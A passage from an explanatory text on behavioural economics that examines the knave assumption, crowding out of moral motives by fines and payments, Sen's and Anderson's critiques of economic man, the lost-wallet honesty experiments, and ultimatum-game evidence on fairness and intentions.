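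The gap is wider when knaves are rare. If a share $k$ of the firms maximises profit and the rest charge their cost of £2, the average markup is $4k$ pounds, while the markup that gives the correct loss is $4\sqrt{k}$ pounds. With one profit-maximiser in ten, the average markup is 40p, but the designer should imagine a firm with a markup of about £1.26.

This doesn't justify assuming that everyone is a knave, which would double the estimated loss in the equal mix from £4 to £8. Brennan and Buchanan claim only that something reasonably close to the textbook monopolist may be the right model. The designer also doesn't need to imagine a single firm. She can instead do what Kornhauser describes, which is to work out the consequences of a rule under each theory of behaviour and weight them by how likely each theory is to be true. Here she would average losses of £8 and £0 to get £4. The monopoly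 example shows why she shouldn't average people before working out the harm they do.

Kornhauser also notes that self-interest is not the worst motive. In this example, a spiteful owner who closed the firm would cause a loss of £32, four times the loss a profit-maximiser would cause. Designing rules for the worst case would therefore mean assuming malice. Generosity can also do harm. Kornhauser says that a butcher who gives meat away sends the wrong signal about what it costs. If the firm gave its product away, it would supply ten units, the last two worth less than £2 each to the people who took them, and the loss would be £2.

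### How a few knaves can change everyone's behaviour

A few selfish people may also make everyone else act selfishly. Brennan and Buchanan found this idea in Hobbes, who wrote that even if the wicked are few, the righteous must be on their guard because they cannot tell who is wicked. Brennan and Buchanan's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which cheating gains a player $1 if the other cooperates and $20 if the other cheats. Each player is mildly altruistic, valuing a dollar for the other at ten cents. The payoffs below fit their description. The figures in brackets add a tenth of the other player's payoff.

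| | The other player cooperates | The other player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $10 (11.0) | –$20 (–18.9) |
| You cheat | $11 (9.0) | $0 (0) |

A mild altruist who expects the other player to cooperate will cooperate too, because 11 is more than 9. But cooperating with a cheat is a disaster. If the chance that the other player will cooperate is $k$, it is worth cooperating only when

$$11k - 18.9(1 - k) > 9k$$

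which requires $k$ to be above about 0.9. If one person in eight is a cheat and nobody can tell which, the other seven will cheat as well.

Kornhauser objects that this kind of argument does not make clear how selfishness would drive out other motives. In some models of evolution, cooperators survive among selfish rivals or even replace them, and in some models of markets, firms that maximise profit are certain to fail eventually. The example above does have a clear mechanism, fear of being cheated, but the 90% threshold depends on the payoffs. If insurance reduced the loss from being cheated from $20 to $1, a mild altruist would do better by cooperating whatever the other player did.

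A good argument for rules that guard against knaves is that such rules protect decent people and let them act decently. But this argument assumes that the rules don't change how willing those people are to act decently.

### Fines and payments that backfire

The main objection to the knave assumption is that rules written for knaves can turn people into knaves. Economists use the term "crowding out" for cases where an incentive aimed at self-interest weakens people's moral or social motives. The British social scientist Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying blood donors undermines their sense of civic duty. In reply, the economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow assumed that payment would simply add to the blood already given out of altruism (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997, *The Cost of Price Incentives*).

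The most famous evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded how often parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres, which the economists had picked at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were more than ten minutes late. By comparison, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks. The average number of late arrivals per centre each week was:

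| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine roughly doubled lateness, which stayed high after the fine was removed. One explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a favour they shouldn't take advantage of, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy as much of as they liked. Gneezy and Rustichini had to add another rule of thumb, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", to explain why lateness didn't fall when the fine ended.

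Gneezy and Rustichini's other explanation doesn't depend on morals. The parents' contract didn't specify what would happen to people who were often late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. The fine led them to think that the worst they faced was a charge of 10 shekels, and they still thought so after it ended. Perfectly selfish parents would react in the same way. Gneezy and Rustichini said that their data could not rule out either explanation, so the best-known example of crowding out may not involve crowding out.

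Another of their experiments is harder to explain without crowding out. They paid people 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test and promised some a little extra for each correct answer. Those offered a tenth of a shekel per answer did worse than those offered nothing extra. The participants had no penalty to learn about, although they might have inferred from such a small reward that the experimenters didn't care much about the answers.

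In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the fine in six of ten centres and this time kept records for each family. Lateness rose again, and it rose further after the fine ended. The increase was larger among families who had often been late before. But when a French city fined parents for late collection from its municipal day-care centres, lateness fell. The city had involved parents in planning the fine, explained the trouble lateness caused the staff, and set the fine according to the length of the delay and the parents' income. It could also exclude children as a last resort. Each of these features could have made a difference.

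Payments can backfire too. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear-waste repository in their community, first without compensation and then with it. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), support fell from 50.8% to 24.6% in a survey of 305 residents and from 41.0% to 27.4% in another of 206. Offers went as high as $8,700 per person, but the amount made no difference. A wealth-seeker who accepts the repository for nothing should also accept it with money on top. One who takes the offer as a sign that the site is dangerous might refuse, so information is a possible explanation here as well. The results also come from surveys, and people who say they can't be bought may behave differently when offered real money.

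Later evidence on blood donation is less favourable to Titmuss. In 2013 the economists Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies of 19 rewards for donors, such as gift cards and paid time off, and found that 18 of the rewards increased donations. Crowding out happens in some settings, but rewards don't always reduce good behaviour.

### When incentives and morals don't add up

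The American economist Samuel Bowles has tried to explain when incentives weaken moral motives. In a 2008 article in *Science* and in *The Moral Economy* (2016), he argued that economists usually treat incentives and morals as separable, assuming that a change in one does not affect the other. John Stuart Mill made the same assumption when he said that motives combine like forces.

Suppose each volunteer gives a museum ten hours a month out of goodwill, and each £1 of hourly pay would add one hour if the goodwill stayed the same. Pay of £2 should then bring the total to 12 hours. But if volunteers feel that any payment turns the work into a job, and give four fewer hours out of goodwill as a result, the total falls to eight. Pay then has to exceed £4 before the museum gets more help than it got for nothing. In a 2012 review of about fifty experiments, Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes called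 this categorical crowding out. They used the term marginal crowding out for a loss that grows with the size of the payment. If each £1 reduces goodwill by half an hour, pay always increases the total, but only by half as much as it would if goodwill stayed the same.

Crowding out therefore doesn't always mean that a designer should use weaker incentives. To get 13 hours, the museum must pay £3 an hour if goodwill is unaffected, £7 under the first kind of crowding out and £6 under the second. If it can't afford that much, it may do better to pay nothing.

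Bowles thought that the message people take from an incentive often matters as much as its size. They may take a fine as a sign that whoever set it distrusts them, or that selfishness is acceptable, and over time they may learn different habits. The message can also be good. In 2002 Ireland put a small tax on plastic shopping bags after a public campaign about litter, and their use fell by more than 90%. Bowles argued that the tax worked with people's sense of decency. That explanation fits the French fine too, but we can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of the charge in either case.

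### Is the knave assumption worth keeping?

Several theorists have concluded that the general case for the assumption fails. Kornhauser did so in 2002, noting that Brennan had given up the position he once shared with Buchanan. Kogelmann (2015), in *Modeling the individual for constitutional choice*, argues that all four existing defences fail: the symmetry between markets and politics, the purpose of the constitutional enterprise, the increasing harm from bad behaviour, and the claim that selfishness crowds out better motives. He concludes that constitutional theorists should stop using economic man unless someone finds a new argument. *Constitutional Design and Politics-as-Exchange* (2018) still defends the model on methodological grounds, as a way to find reforms that would benefit all citizens.

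Kornhauser's best example shows how a designer who assumes that everyone is selfish can miss a procedure that works. In a model by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, a panel of experts has to decide a case. If the experts care only about being on the winning side, no procedure can guarantee the best decision. If they care only about getting the case right, they may still settle on a worse one. But if they care about both, there is a procedure that leads only to the best decision.

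The critics are right that no argument here justifies designing every rule for knaves alone. But Kogelmann's conclusion is too strong if it means that designers should stop asking what a knave would do. The customer with the building contract has good reason to ask, as long as she also considers how an honest builder would respond to it. A contract so distrustful that only dishonest builders will sign it makes her problem worse.

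Frey (1997), in *From the Price to the Crowding Effect*, suggests that giving people more say is another way to keep their good motives. He reports that direct participation in politics through referendums tends to raise civic virtue. This supports trusting citizens with decisions, though it doesn't show how much discretion is safe to give officials.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit offered a more detailed alternative in a 1996 essay on institutional design. He thought self-interest was usually a standby motive. Most of the time, people do what they think they ought to do as a friend, a nurse or a civil servant, without working out what they will gain. They start to calculate only when something alerts them that their interests are at risk. On this view, economic man can explain why a habit lasts, because people would drop it if it harmed their interests too much, even if they don't normally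 think about those interests.

Pettit therefore wanted designers to begin with the people who would comply anyway. They should first try to select suitable people for a job and give them suitable options, for example by keeping anyone with a stake in the outcome off a jury. If they need rewards or penalties, they should choose ones that support people's existing reasons for acting well, such as the good opinion of colleagues. They should reserve heavier penalties for the few knaves and increase them in stages when milder measures fail.

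A day-care centre could follow this advice by first asking late parents for an explanation, then warning them, and fining only those who kept coming late. It would lose little if a selfish parent exploited the first two stages. The approach is much riskier when one offence can do lasting damage. For example, a general who uses the army to seize power may leave nobody able to impose the next penalty.

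## The values the model leaves out

The nurses and civil servants Pettit describes mostly do what they think they ought to, without working out what they will gain. Economic man could do the same, because the model does not specify his ends. But the model does not distinguish between someone who acts from duty and someone who does the same thing for pleasure.

Economists had a principled reason for ignoring the difference. The English economist Lionel Robbins gave it in 1932, when he defined economics as the study of how people pursue their ends with "scarce means which have alternative uses". Howson (2020) writes in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance* that many people credit him with what is still the most widely used definition of the subject. Robbins took ends as given. He wrote that they might be noble or base, and that they concerned the economist only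 when achieving some meant giving up others. The economics blogger DBx (2023) calls this point almost trite to a well-trained economist.

Suppose a woman can spend a free evening earning £60 in overtime or visiting a friend in hospital. An economist who follows Robbins can tell her that the visit costs £60 and, if she goes, can record that she ranked it above the money. The economist does not record her reason, which may be that she enjoys her friend's company, promised to come, or is trying to become a better friend. The reason matters if she finds her friend asleep. If she came for the company, she will probably leave, but if she promised to come, she may sit by the bed for an hour.

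Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist whom Robbins cited, went further and argued that reason could not judge ultimate ends at all, so it was no more rational to seek the riches of Croesus than the poverty of a Buddhist monk. Laera (2025), in *Value neutrality and the question of ends in teleological economic definitions*, objects that this is itself a philosophical claim about reason and therefore not neutral. The objection works against Mises, but Robbins could set the question of ends aside without denying that it has an answer. Laera also points out that Robbins's definition assumes that people's means do not change their ends. This is a more serious problem, because Simmel's misers show that the assumption is sometimes false.

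### Sen on commitment

In the best-known protest against this picture of human motives, *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen (1977) complained that economists treat choice as the only evidence of what people value. It reminded him of an exam he once took in Calcutta, in which he had to compare two characters in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and say whom he would choose.

Sen distinguished two ways of caring about other people. If you try to stop torture because hearing about it makes you feel sick, you act from sympathy. If hearing about it makes you feel no worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you act from commitment. Sympathy fits easily into a utility function because the other person's suffering lowers your own welfare. Someone moved only by sympathy could feel better by avoiding the news. Commitment is harder to fit in because it can lead people to do things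 that leave them worse off, even counting their feelings about others.

One of Amartya Sen's examples is about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy politely tells the second to choose, and is annoyed when the second takes the large apple. The second asks which he would have taken, and the first says the small one. "Then what are you complaining about?" asks the second. If the first boy would have taken the small apple because he enjoyed seeing others eat well, he has lost nothing. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken the small one out of good manners, although he wanted the large one.

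Sen thought a person who used a single ranking for choices, welfare and morals must be "a bit of a fool". He proposed that people also rank their rankings. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains this with someone who prefers lamb to vegetarian food but wishes she didn't. She ranks lamb first but would rather rank vegetarian food first, and she may order the vegetarian dish for that reason.

This account describes a familiar conflict but does not predict its outcome. *Amartya Sen's commitments* notes that nobody has a good theory of how principles, loyalties and self-interest combine into a decision. Sen also accepted that economists could not measure commitment from choices alone and would need to ask people about their reasons, which many economists since Pareto had hoped to avoid.

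### Weber on acting regardless of the result

Someone committed in Sen's sense may still care a great deal about results, since the point of opposing torture is to stop it. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, the German sociologist Max Weber described value-rational action, in which people do what they consciously believe is right in itself, because of duty, honour, religion or loyalty to a cause, whether or not they are likely to succeed. He distinguished this from instrumentally rational action, in which people weigh means, ends and side effects.

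A pacifist may refuse to be conscripted even though he knows the army will call up another man in his place. If he wanted only to weaken the army, he might do better to enlist and serve badly. He refuses because he believes that he himself must not kill.

Weber thought value-rational people could work out the consequences of their principles carefully and consistently, and he put habit and strong emotion in separate categories. He admitted that value-rational people look irrational from a purely instrumental point of view, and that they look more so the more absolute the value is. He also described someone who treats competing ends simply as wants and satisfies them in order of urgency, which he connected with the economists' principle of marginal utility, so economic man was one special case in his scheme.

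### Anderson on ways of valuing

A utility function records how highly a person ranks something. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that this leaves out the way the person values it. People love their children, respect strangers, admire paintings and use tools. These attitudes call for different behaviour, and she thought people act rationally when their behaviour expresses the right attitude.

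Suppose a thief takes a woman's bicycle and her grandmother's ring, each of which would sell for £300. A cheque for £300 fully replaces the bicycle but not the ring. An economist can reply that she valued the ring above its market price, perhaps at £2,000. That may be a good estimate of what she would pay to get it back, but it doesn't explain why she would have thought it wrong to melt the ring down for a small profit, or why she would willingly give it to a daughter but be offended by a stranger's offer to buy it.

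Anderson applied this argument to cost–benefit analysis, in which officials may value an endangered species, or a lower risk of death, by what people would pay for it. She objected that this treats citizens as consumers with private tastes, when many of them have views about what their society ought to protect. A government with £10 million must still choose between a safer road and a nature reserve, but she argued that people can choose for good reasons without converting everything into one unit. Sen and Williams made a similar point about ethics. They said that a person may hold several values that have no common measure, so anyone who thinks a rational person must bring every decision under one criterion has to argue for it.

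### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers have an argument that some values really do lack a common measure. It resembles the case of the woman with gaps in her preferences between a law firm and an orchestra, but it is about how good the two careers are, whatever she happens to prefer:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The law career with an extra £500 a year is better than the law career as first offered.
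3. The law career with the extra £500 is still not better than the orchestra.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
5. Therefore the two original careers are not equally good, although neither is better.

The philosopher Joseph Raz called such options incommensurable.

Critics usually attack the first and third steps by arguing that the person choosing may not know which career is better. One might be better by the equivalent of £10,000 a year, and if she can't tell which, an extra £500 will not settle the matter. Ruth Chang, an American philosopher, answered with a case in which ignorance is less likely. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. She has tasted all three,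 and there is no hidden fact about what she likes.

Chang concluded that the drinks are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The British philosopher John Broome suggested instead that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, so in some cases it may be neither true nor false that one career is better than another. An economist predicting job changes needn't choose between Chang's view and Broome's, because on either one a small pay rise may have no effect on someone who is undecided, while £50,000 might persuade her at once. So incommensurability does not mean that people refuse every trade.

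### Wanting to want something else

People also try to change their own values. In a 1971 article, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two addicts who both crave a drug and take it. The unwilling addict also wants not to crave it, or at least wants the craving not to determine what he does. Frankfurt called this a second-order desire. The other addict, whom he called a wanton, has cravings and other desires but doesn't care which of them he acts on.

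An unwilling addict and a wanton addict will look the same to an economist who sees only that both buy the drug every day. They will behave differently if a clinic opens, because the unwilling addict has a reason to enrol. Economic man is like the wanton in that he ranks his options but has no view about whether his ranking is a good one to have.

Unlike the unwilling addict, who knows what he would rather want, the people the philosopher Agnes Callard discussed in *Aspiration* (2018) are still finding out. Callard's example is a student who takes a music class because she wants to appreciate classical music. For now, she may have to promise herself chocolate to get to the end of a symphony. She can't be listening for pleasure in the music, since she gets little from it. The chocolate isn't really her reason either, because she could eat it without listening. Callard argued that the student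 is acting rationally on a value she only partly grasps and expects to understand better later.

George Stigler and Gary Becker offered an economic answer to this case in a 1977 article, long before Callard wrote. They argued that music lovers' tastes stay the same, but listening builds a skill that makes later listening more rewarding. On this account the student is investing, like a trainee who accepts low pay to earn more later. The theory can explain why young people have more reason to start, since they have more years to enjoy the result. But it assumes that the student already wants what the trained listener gets, and Callard's student doesn't know enough about it to rank it against a year of film-going. She can also be criticised if the value she is trying to acquire isn't worth having, a criticism that doesn't apply to an investor who has only misjudged the returns.

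### Lost wallets in forty countries

*Civic honesty around the globe*, published by Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues in 2019, reports the largest test of whether values like these can outweigh money. Research assistants took 17,303 wallets to banks, hotels, museums, post offices and police stations in 355 cities. Each time, the assistant claimed to have found the wallet in the street, asked an employee to deal with it, and left without giving contact details. The wallets were transparent and held a key, a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held local money worth $13.45. The researchers counted how many employees emailed the owner within 100 days.

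Employees reported 51% of the wallets with money and 40% of those without, although a wealth-seeker has more reason to keep a wallet with money in it. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries, and money did not significantly reduce it in any country. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. They then asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading academic economists to predict the American results.

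| Money in the wallet | Reported in the three countries | Public's average prediction for the US | Economists' average prediction for the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

Both groups overestimated how often people would report empty wallets, and both were wrong about the effect of money. Among the economists, 49% predicted that more money would mean fewer reports, and only 29% predicted the increase that occurred. The public did worse, with 64% predicting fewer reports and 18% predicting the increase.

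Cohn and colleagues looked for selfish explanations of the pattern. Security cameras, the presence of other people and differences between American states' lost-property laws did not explain it. The wallets that the researchers collected still held more than 98% of the money, so employees had not pocketed the cash before returning them. In surveys, people did not expect a larger reward for returning more money.

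The researchers' own explanation has four parts, which can be put in a simple form. An employee reports a wallet containing $m$ dollars if

$$a(m) + t(m) > m + c$$

where $a$ is concern for the owner, $t$ is the discomfort of feeling like a thief, and $c$ is the trouble of writing the email. Concern for the owner mattered, since employees reported 9.2 percentage points fewer wallets when the key was missing, and the key was useless to anyone else. But it can't explain the effect of money by itself. If an employee values a stranger's dollar at 30 cents, each extra dollar in the wallet adds 30 cents to the left side and a dollar to the right. The discomfort of feeling like a thief must add more than the missing 70 cents. In surveys, people did say that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

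These results are evidence against the model of people as wealth-seekers, but less clearly against Edgeworth's self-interested agent. Someone who returns a wallet to avoid feeling like a thief is protecting their own peace of mind. Sen's committed person would return it even if they were sure to forget doing so by the next day. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two motives for returning a wallet.

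### Is an email a good measure of honesty?

Critics have mostly attacked the use of email, especially in China, where reporting rates were lowest. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment there and also tried to get the wallets back. They received about as few emails as before but recovered around 78% of the wallets. They suggested that people in more collectivist places keep a wallet safe without contacting the owner.

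The original researchers replied in *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"* that the link with collectivism came from a statistical error. The replication had included both a separate term for each city and a measure of collectivism that was fixed for each city, so their effects could not be separated. Changing the baseline city should have made no difference, but it switched the effect from positive to negative. *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS* (2024), a statistics blog post, also describes this as a mistake.

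Wallets with money also prompted more emails in the Chinese replication, but they were less likely to come back complete. *Additional Details* calls this comparison biased, because nobody can steal money from a wallet that never had any. In simulations where money had no effect on honesty, the same method found a significant difference 41% of the time instead of the expected 5%. Even so, money was missing from almost a tenth of the recovered wallets that had contained some, so not everyone who kept a wallet safe was honest.

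The choice of email probably did affect how honest China looked. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs…*, put a code on each wallet that opened a page in WeChat, a popular messaging app, and 59.3% of finders in Beijing and Shanghai got in touch. In the original study, 7% of wallets without money were reported by email, though Hung and colleagues warn that the designs differ too much for a direct comparison. Cohn told the South China Morning Post, in *Lost wallet project finds country falls short on honesty*, that China still came last after his team allowed for how much businesses use email. Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues (2022) supported the measure by finding that reporting rates help to predict countries' economic development and the effectiveness of their governments. The dispute casts doubt on the ranking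 of countries, but much less on the finding about money, because employees within each country had the same means of reporting both kinds of wallet.

### Money for sacred land

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues studied people with much more at stake than a lost wallet. They asked 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about imaginary peace deals. Each deal required the participant's own side to give up something important. Settlers, for example, considered giving up land, and refugees considered giving up the right of return. Some participants read only this deal, others read it with an added benefit, such as money or a life free of violence, and the rest read a version in which the enemy also made a symbolic concession over something it held sacred.

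The researchers separated people who thought the issue could never be traded from those who thought a compromise might be acceptable. Among people who refused any trade, the added benefit increased anger and support for violence. A symbolic concession from the other side, which brought no material gain, reduced both.

This is what we would expect from Anderson's theory. To someone who thinks the land is holy, an offer of money treats it as real estate, while a concession from the enemy shows respect. People may instead have taken the money as a sign that the deal was otherwise bad, as some Swiss residents may have done when offered money to accept a nuclear-waste repository. But that should have made people who were open to compromise suspicious too, and they did not react with the same anger. As with other surveys about imaginary offers, the study's weakness is that nobody had to turn down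 real money.

### Values as constraints or preferences

A defender of economic man can accept all these findings and put the missing values back in. One method is to treat them as constraints. Let $A$ be the set of things a person regards as permissible. She then solves

$$\max u(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p \cdot x \le m \ \text{ and } \ x \in A$$

Constraints describe a vegetarian shopper well. Meat is outside $A$ at any price, and she responds normally to the prices of apples and pears. But constraints are too rigid for most principles, since someone who keeps promises will usually break one to save a life. They also fail to explain the settlers' anger. If giving up the land is outside $A$, an offer of money should make no difference, yet it made the settlers angrier.

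The other method is to count values among a person's preferences. Daniel Hausman has worked out the best version. He argues that a preference in economics is a total comparative evaluation, a ranking that takes account of everything the person considers relevant to the choice. If a woman ranks ways to spend an evening by how much she would enjoy them, or by how much they would help her friend, each ranking is only partial. Her preference combines both with her promises and principles. Her preference, her beliefs and the options open to her together determine what she does.

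On Hausman's account, a woman who visits the hospital out of duty prefers to go, as does the traveller who nurses a sick aunt in Cardiff. Hausman can therefore accept Sen's point that people's choices don't always serve their own welfare, but he denies that this is an objection to the concept of preference. For example, a voter may want one party to win the Senate while knowing that the result won't affect her.

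*What Preferences Really Are* (2018) objects that economists do not need an explicit definition of this kind, but still calls Hausman's account a useful model of the theory. Hausman admits that nobody could form a complete and consistent ranking of everything, so economists who assume one are idealising. This is safest when the options are few, as with a shortlist of cars. He also thinks the model is a poor guide to how people deliberate. It can include an unwilling addict's wish to be cured, for example, but it begins only after the addict has weighed that wish against the craving.

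### What happens to the general laws

Hausman's reply makes economic man much more realistic, but economists lose some of the predictions they wanted him for. In the wallet formula, a purely self-interested person has $a = t = 0$, so every extra dollar makes keeping the wallet more attractive. That conclusion applies to everyone, and an economist can reach it without meeting any of them. Once the other motives are included, the effect of an extra dollar on the case for returning the wallet is

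$$a'(m) + t'(m) - 1$$

where $a'$ and $t'$ are the amounts by which the two motives grow. This may be positive or negative. The economist has to find out which, and the answer in Poland may not hold for another country or for a wallet with $10,000 in it.

The compensated law of demand has a similar problem. Its proof relied on a shopper having turned down a basket when it was cheaper, and that works only if the basket is the same option at both prices. Apples remain the same good when their price changes, but a settler may see giving up land for money as a quite different act from giving it up freely. An economist can list the two acts as separate options, but then the settler's choice about one is no longer evidence of what he will choose about the other.

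Money is still useful to him. He could spend it on his children or his synagogue, and he presumably wants a higher wage as much as anyone. Money serves almost any end, but people also care about how they get it, which the economist's budget line does not represent. The general laws should still work for exchanges that people see nothing wrong with, such as buying fruit or moving to a better-paid job, but an economist must know which exchanges those are before applying the laws.

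## The intentions the model leaves out

People care how they get money and why others treat them as they do. Many will pay to punish someone who they think meant to cheat them. A ranking of outcomes leaves out intentions, both in the sense of a person's reasons for acting and in the sense of plans that people make in advance and then keep to.

### The ultimatum game

In 1982 the German economists Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiments with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money with the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. In most versions the players are anonymous and play only once.

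If both players were wealth-maximisers, the responder would accept a penny, because a penny is more than nothing, and the proposer would foresee this and offer a penny. The responder could threaten to refuse anything less than half, but carrying out the threat would cost her money and, in a single game, gain her nothing.

Real players behave differently. In 2004 Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and responders refused 16% of offers. Fear of refusal probably explains part of the proposers' generosity. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, where partners could not refuse, students gave away only 23% when a token was worth the same to both. The refusals are harder to explain, since a responder who turns down £2 out of £10 gives up £2 to make a stranger £8 poorer.

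Higher stakes make people less willing to refuse low offers. In *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, Rabin (1993) guessed that most people would refuse 10 cents out of a dollar but that the vast majority would accept $1 million out of $10 million. In 2011 Steffen Andersen and colleagues reported an experiment in north-east India in which the largest sum, 20,000 rupees, was worth roughly 200 days' work. Most offers were low, but only one of the 24 responders playing for that sum refused.

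### Fifteen small-scale societies

Most of the early players were students in rich countries. Average offers among students usually fall between 43% and 48%. A team led by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich took the game to fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and reported the results in 2001 and, at greater length, in 2005. In the 2001 report, average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

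Machiguenga responders behaved much like wealth-maximisers, refusing only one offer although most were low. But among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, proposers often offered more than half, and responders often refused these offers. In these societies, accepting a large gift puts the receiver in debt to the giver, who may ask for repayment at an awkward time. The researchers thought players had carried this custom into the game.

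The team ranked the societies by how much people relied on markets and by how much they gained from working with others outside the family. Offers were higher where either was greater, and together the two measures accounted for 68% of the variation between groups in the 2001 analysis. Differences between individuals, such as wealth, age and sex, explained little. If buying and selling taught people to act like economic man, offers should have been lower where people relied more on markets. But the finding is a correlation across a small number of groups. Trade may teach people to deal fairly with strangers, or people who already do so may find it easier to trade.

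### One offer with different alternatives

When a responder refuses £2 out of £10, she may object to the unequal split or to the proposer's decision to suggest it. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, separated these motives by limiting the proposer to two options. In each of four games, one option was to keep eight points and give the responder two. The other option varied, and in one game it was the same split, so the proposer had no real choice.

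A responder who cares only about her own money accepts two points in every game. One who cares about how the money is divided may refuse, but she should refuse in all four games or in none, because accepting always gives the proposer eight points and her two, and refusing always leaves both with nothing. Yet 44% refused when the proposer could have split the points equally, and only 9% refused when the alternative was for the proposer to keep everything. The same people played all four games, so many of them must have changed their answer from one game to another.

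Güney and Newell (2013), in *Fairness overrides reputation*, repeated the experiment with 50 Australian students. They then told another 45 that a coin toss would decide which of the two options the proposer offered. The table gives the share of responders who refused the 8–2 split:

| What the proposer could have offered instead | Original experiment | Australian repeat | Australian repeat with a coin toss |
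|---|---|---|---|
| Five points each | 44% | 60% | 37% |
| Two for the proposer, eight for the responder | 27% | 42% | 33% |
| Nothing else | 18% | 14% | 22% |
| Ten for the proposer, none for the responder | 9% | 18% | 15% |

The coin toss made the biggest difference in the first row, where the proposer had been most to blame, but the four rates still differed. Some people seem to resent missing out on an equal split even when bad luck is the cause.

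Sally Blount had already compared offers made by people with offers set by chance in 1995, by asking participants for the smallest share of $10 they would accept. The average was $2.91 when the proposer would keep the rest and $1.20 when a random device set the offer. It fell less when a third person with no stake in the result set the offer. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2000) criticised the comparison in *Testing Theories of Fairness* because participants facing human proposers had also had to decide what they themselves would offer, which may have affected their answers. In one version, Blount also misled participants into thinking that the offers came from real proposers.

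Their own experiment avoided both problems. Each player began with 12 points. The first could take up to six points from the second, or give away up to six, which the experimenters tripled. The second could then hand points back as a reward, or punish the first player by giving up points to remove three times as many. In one version the first player chose the opening move, and in the other an experimenter decided it by rolling dice in front of the second player, with odds that matched the choices people had made in an earlier study.

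Second players rewarded and punished much less when dice determined the first player's move. With the dice, 30% of them neither rewarded nor punished, compared with none when the first player chose. But on average they still responded to the outcome of the roll, so the result mattered to them as well as the intention.

### Rabin's kindness function

Rabin had worked out a mathematical theory of such behaviour ten years before the four-game experiment. He measured how kind one player is to another by comparing what she gives with what she could have given:

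$$f = \frac{\pi - \pi^{e}}{\pi^{\max} - \pi^{\min}}$$

Here $\pi$ is what the other player gets, and $\pi^{\max}$ and $\pi^{\min}$ are the most and the least she could have given him. The equitable payoff $\pi^{e}$ is halfway between the most and the least, leaving out wasteful options that make one player worse off without helping the other. A player then maximises

$$U = \text{own money} + f_{\text{other}}\,(1 + f_{\text{own}})$$

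where $f_{\text{other}}$ is how kind she believes the other player is being to her. If it is positive, she gains by being kind in return, and if it is negative, she gains by being unkind.

Rabin applied this to a prisoner's dilemma with the following payoffs to you, where $X$ sets the size of the stakes:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $4X$ | $0$ |
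| You defect | $6X$ | $X$ |

Suppose you both expect cooperation. The other player can give you $4X$ by cooperating or nothing by defecting, so the equitable payoff is $2X$ and the kindness of cooperating is $(4X - 2X)/4X = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The same sum applies to you, so your cooperation also scores ½ and your defection would score –½. Your two options are worth

$$U(\text{cooperate}) = 4X + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 4X + 0.75$$

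$$U(\text{defect}) = 6X + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 6X + 0.25$$

You cooperate if $X$ is less than ¼. With larger stakes the money wins, much as it did in India.

If you both expect defection, the other player is giving you $X$ when he could have given you $6X$, which scores –½. Cooperating is then worth –0.75 to you and defecting is worth $X - 0.25$, so you defect whatever the stakes.

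Ordinary altruism can't produce this pattern. Cooperating costs you $2X$ and gives the other player an extra $4X$ if he cooperates, but it costs you only $X$ and gives him an extra $5X$ if he defects. Anyone who would make the first sacrifice out of concern for his payoff would also make the second.

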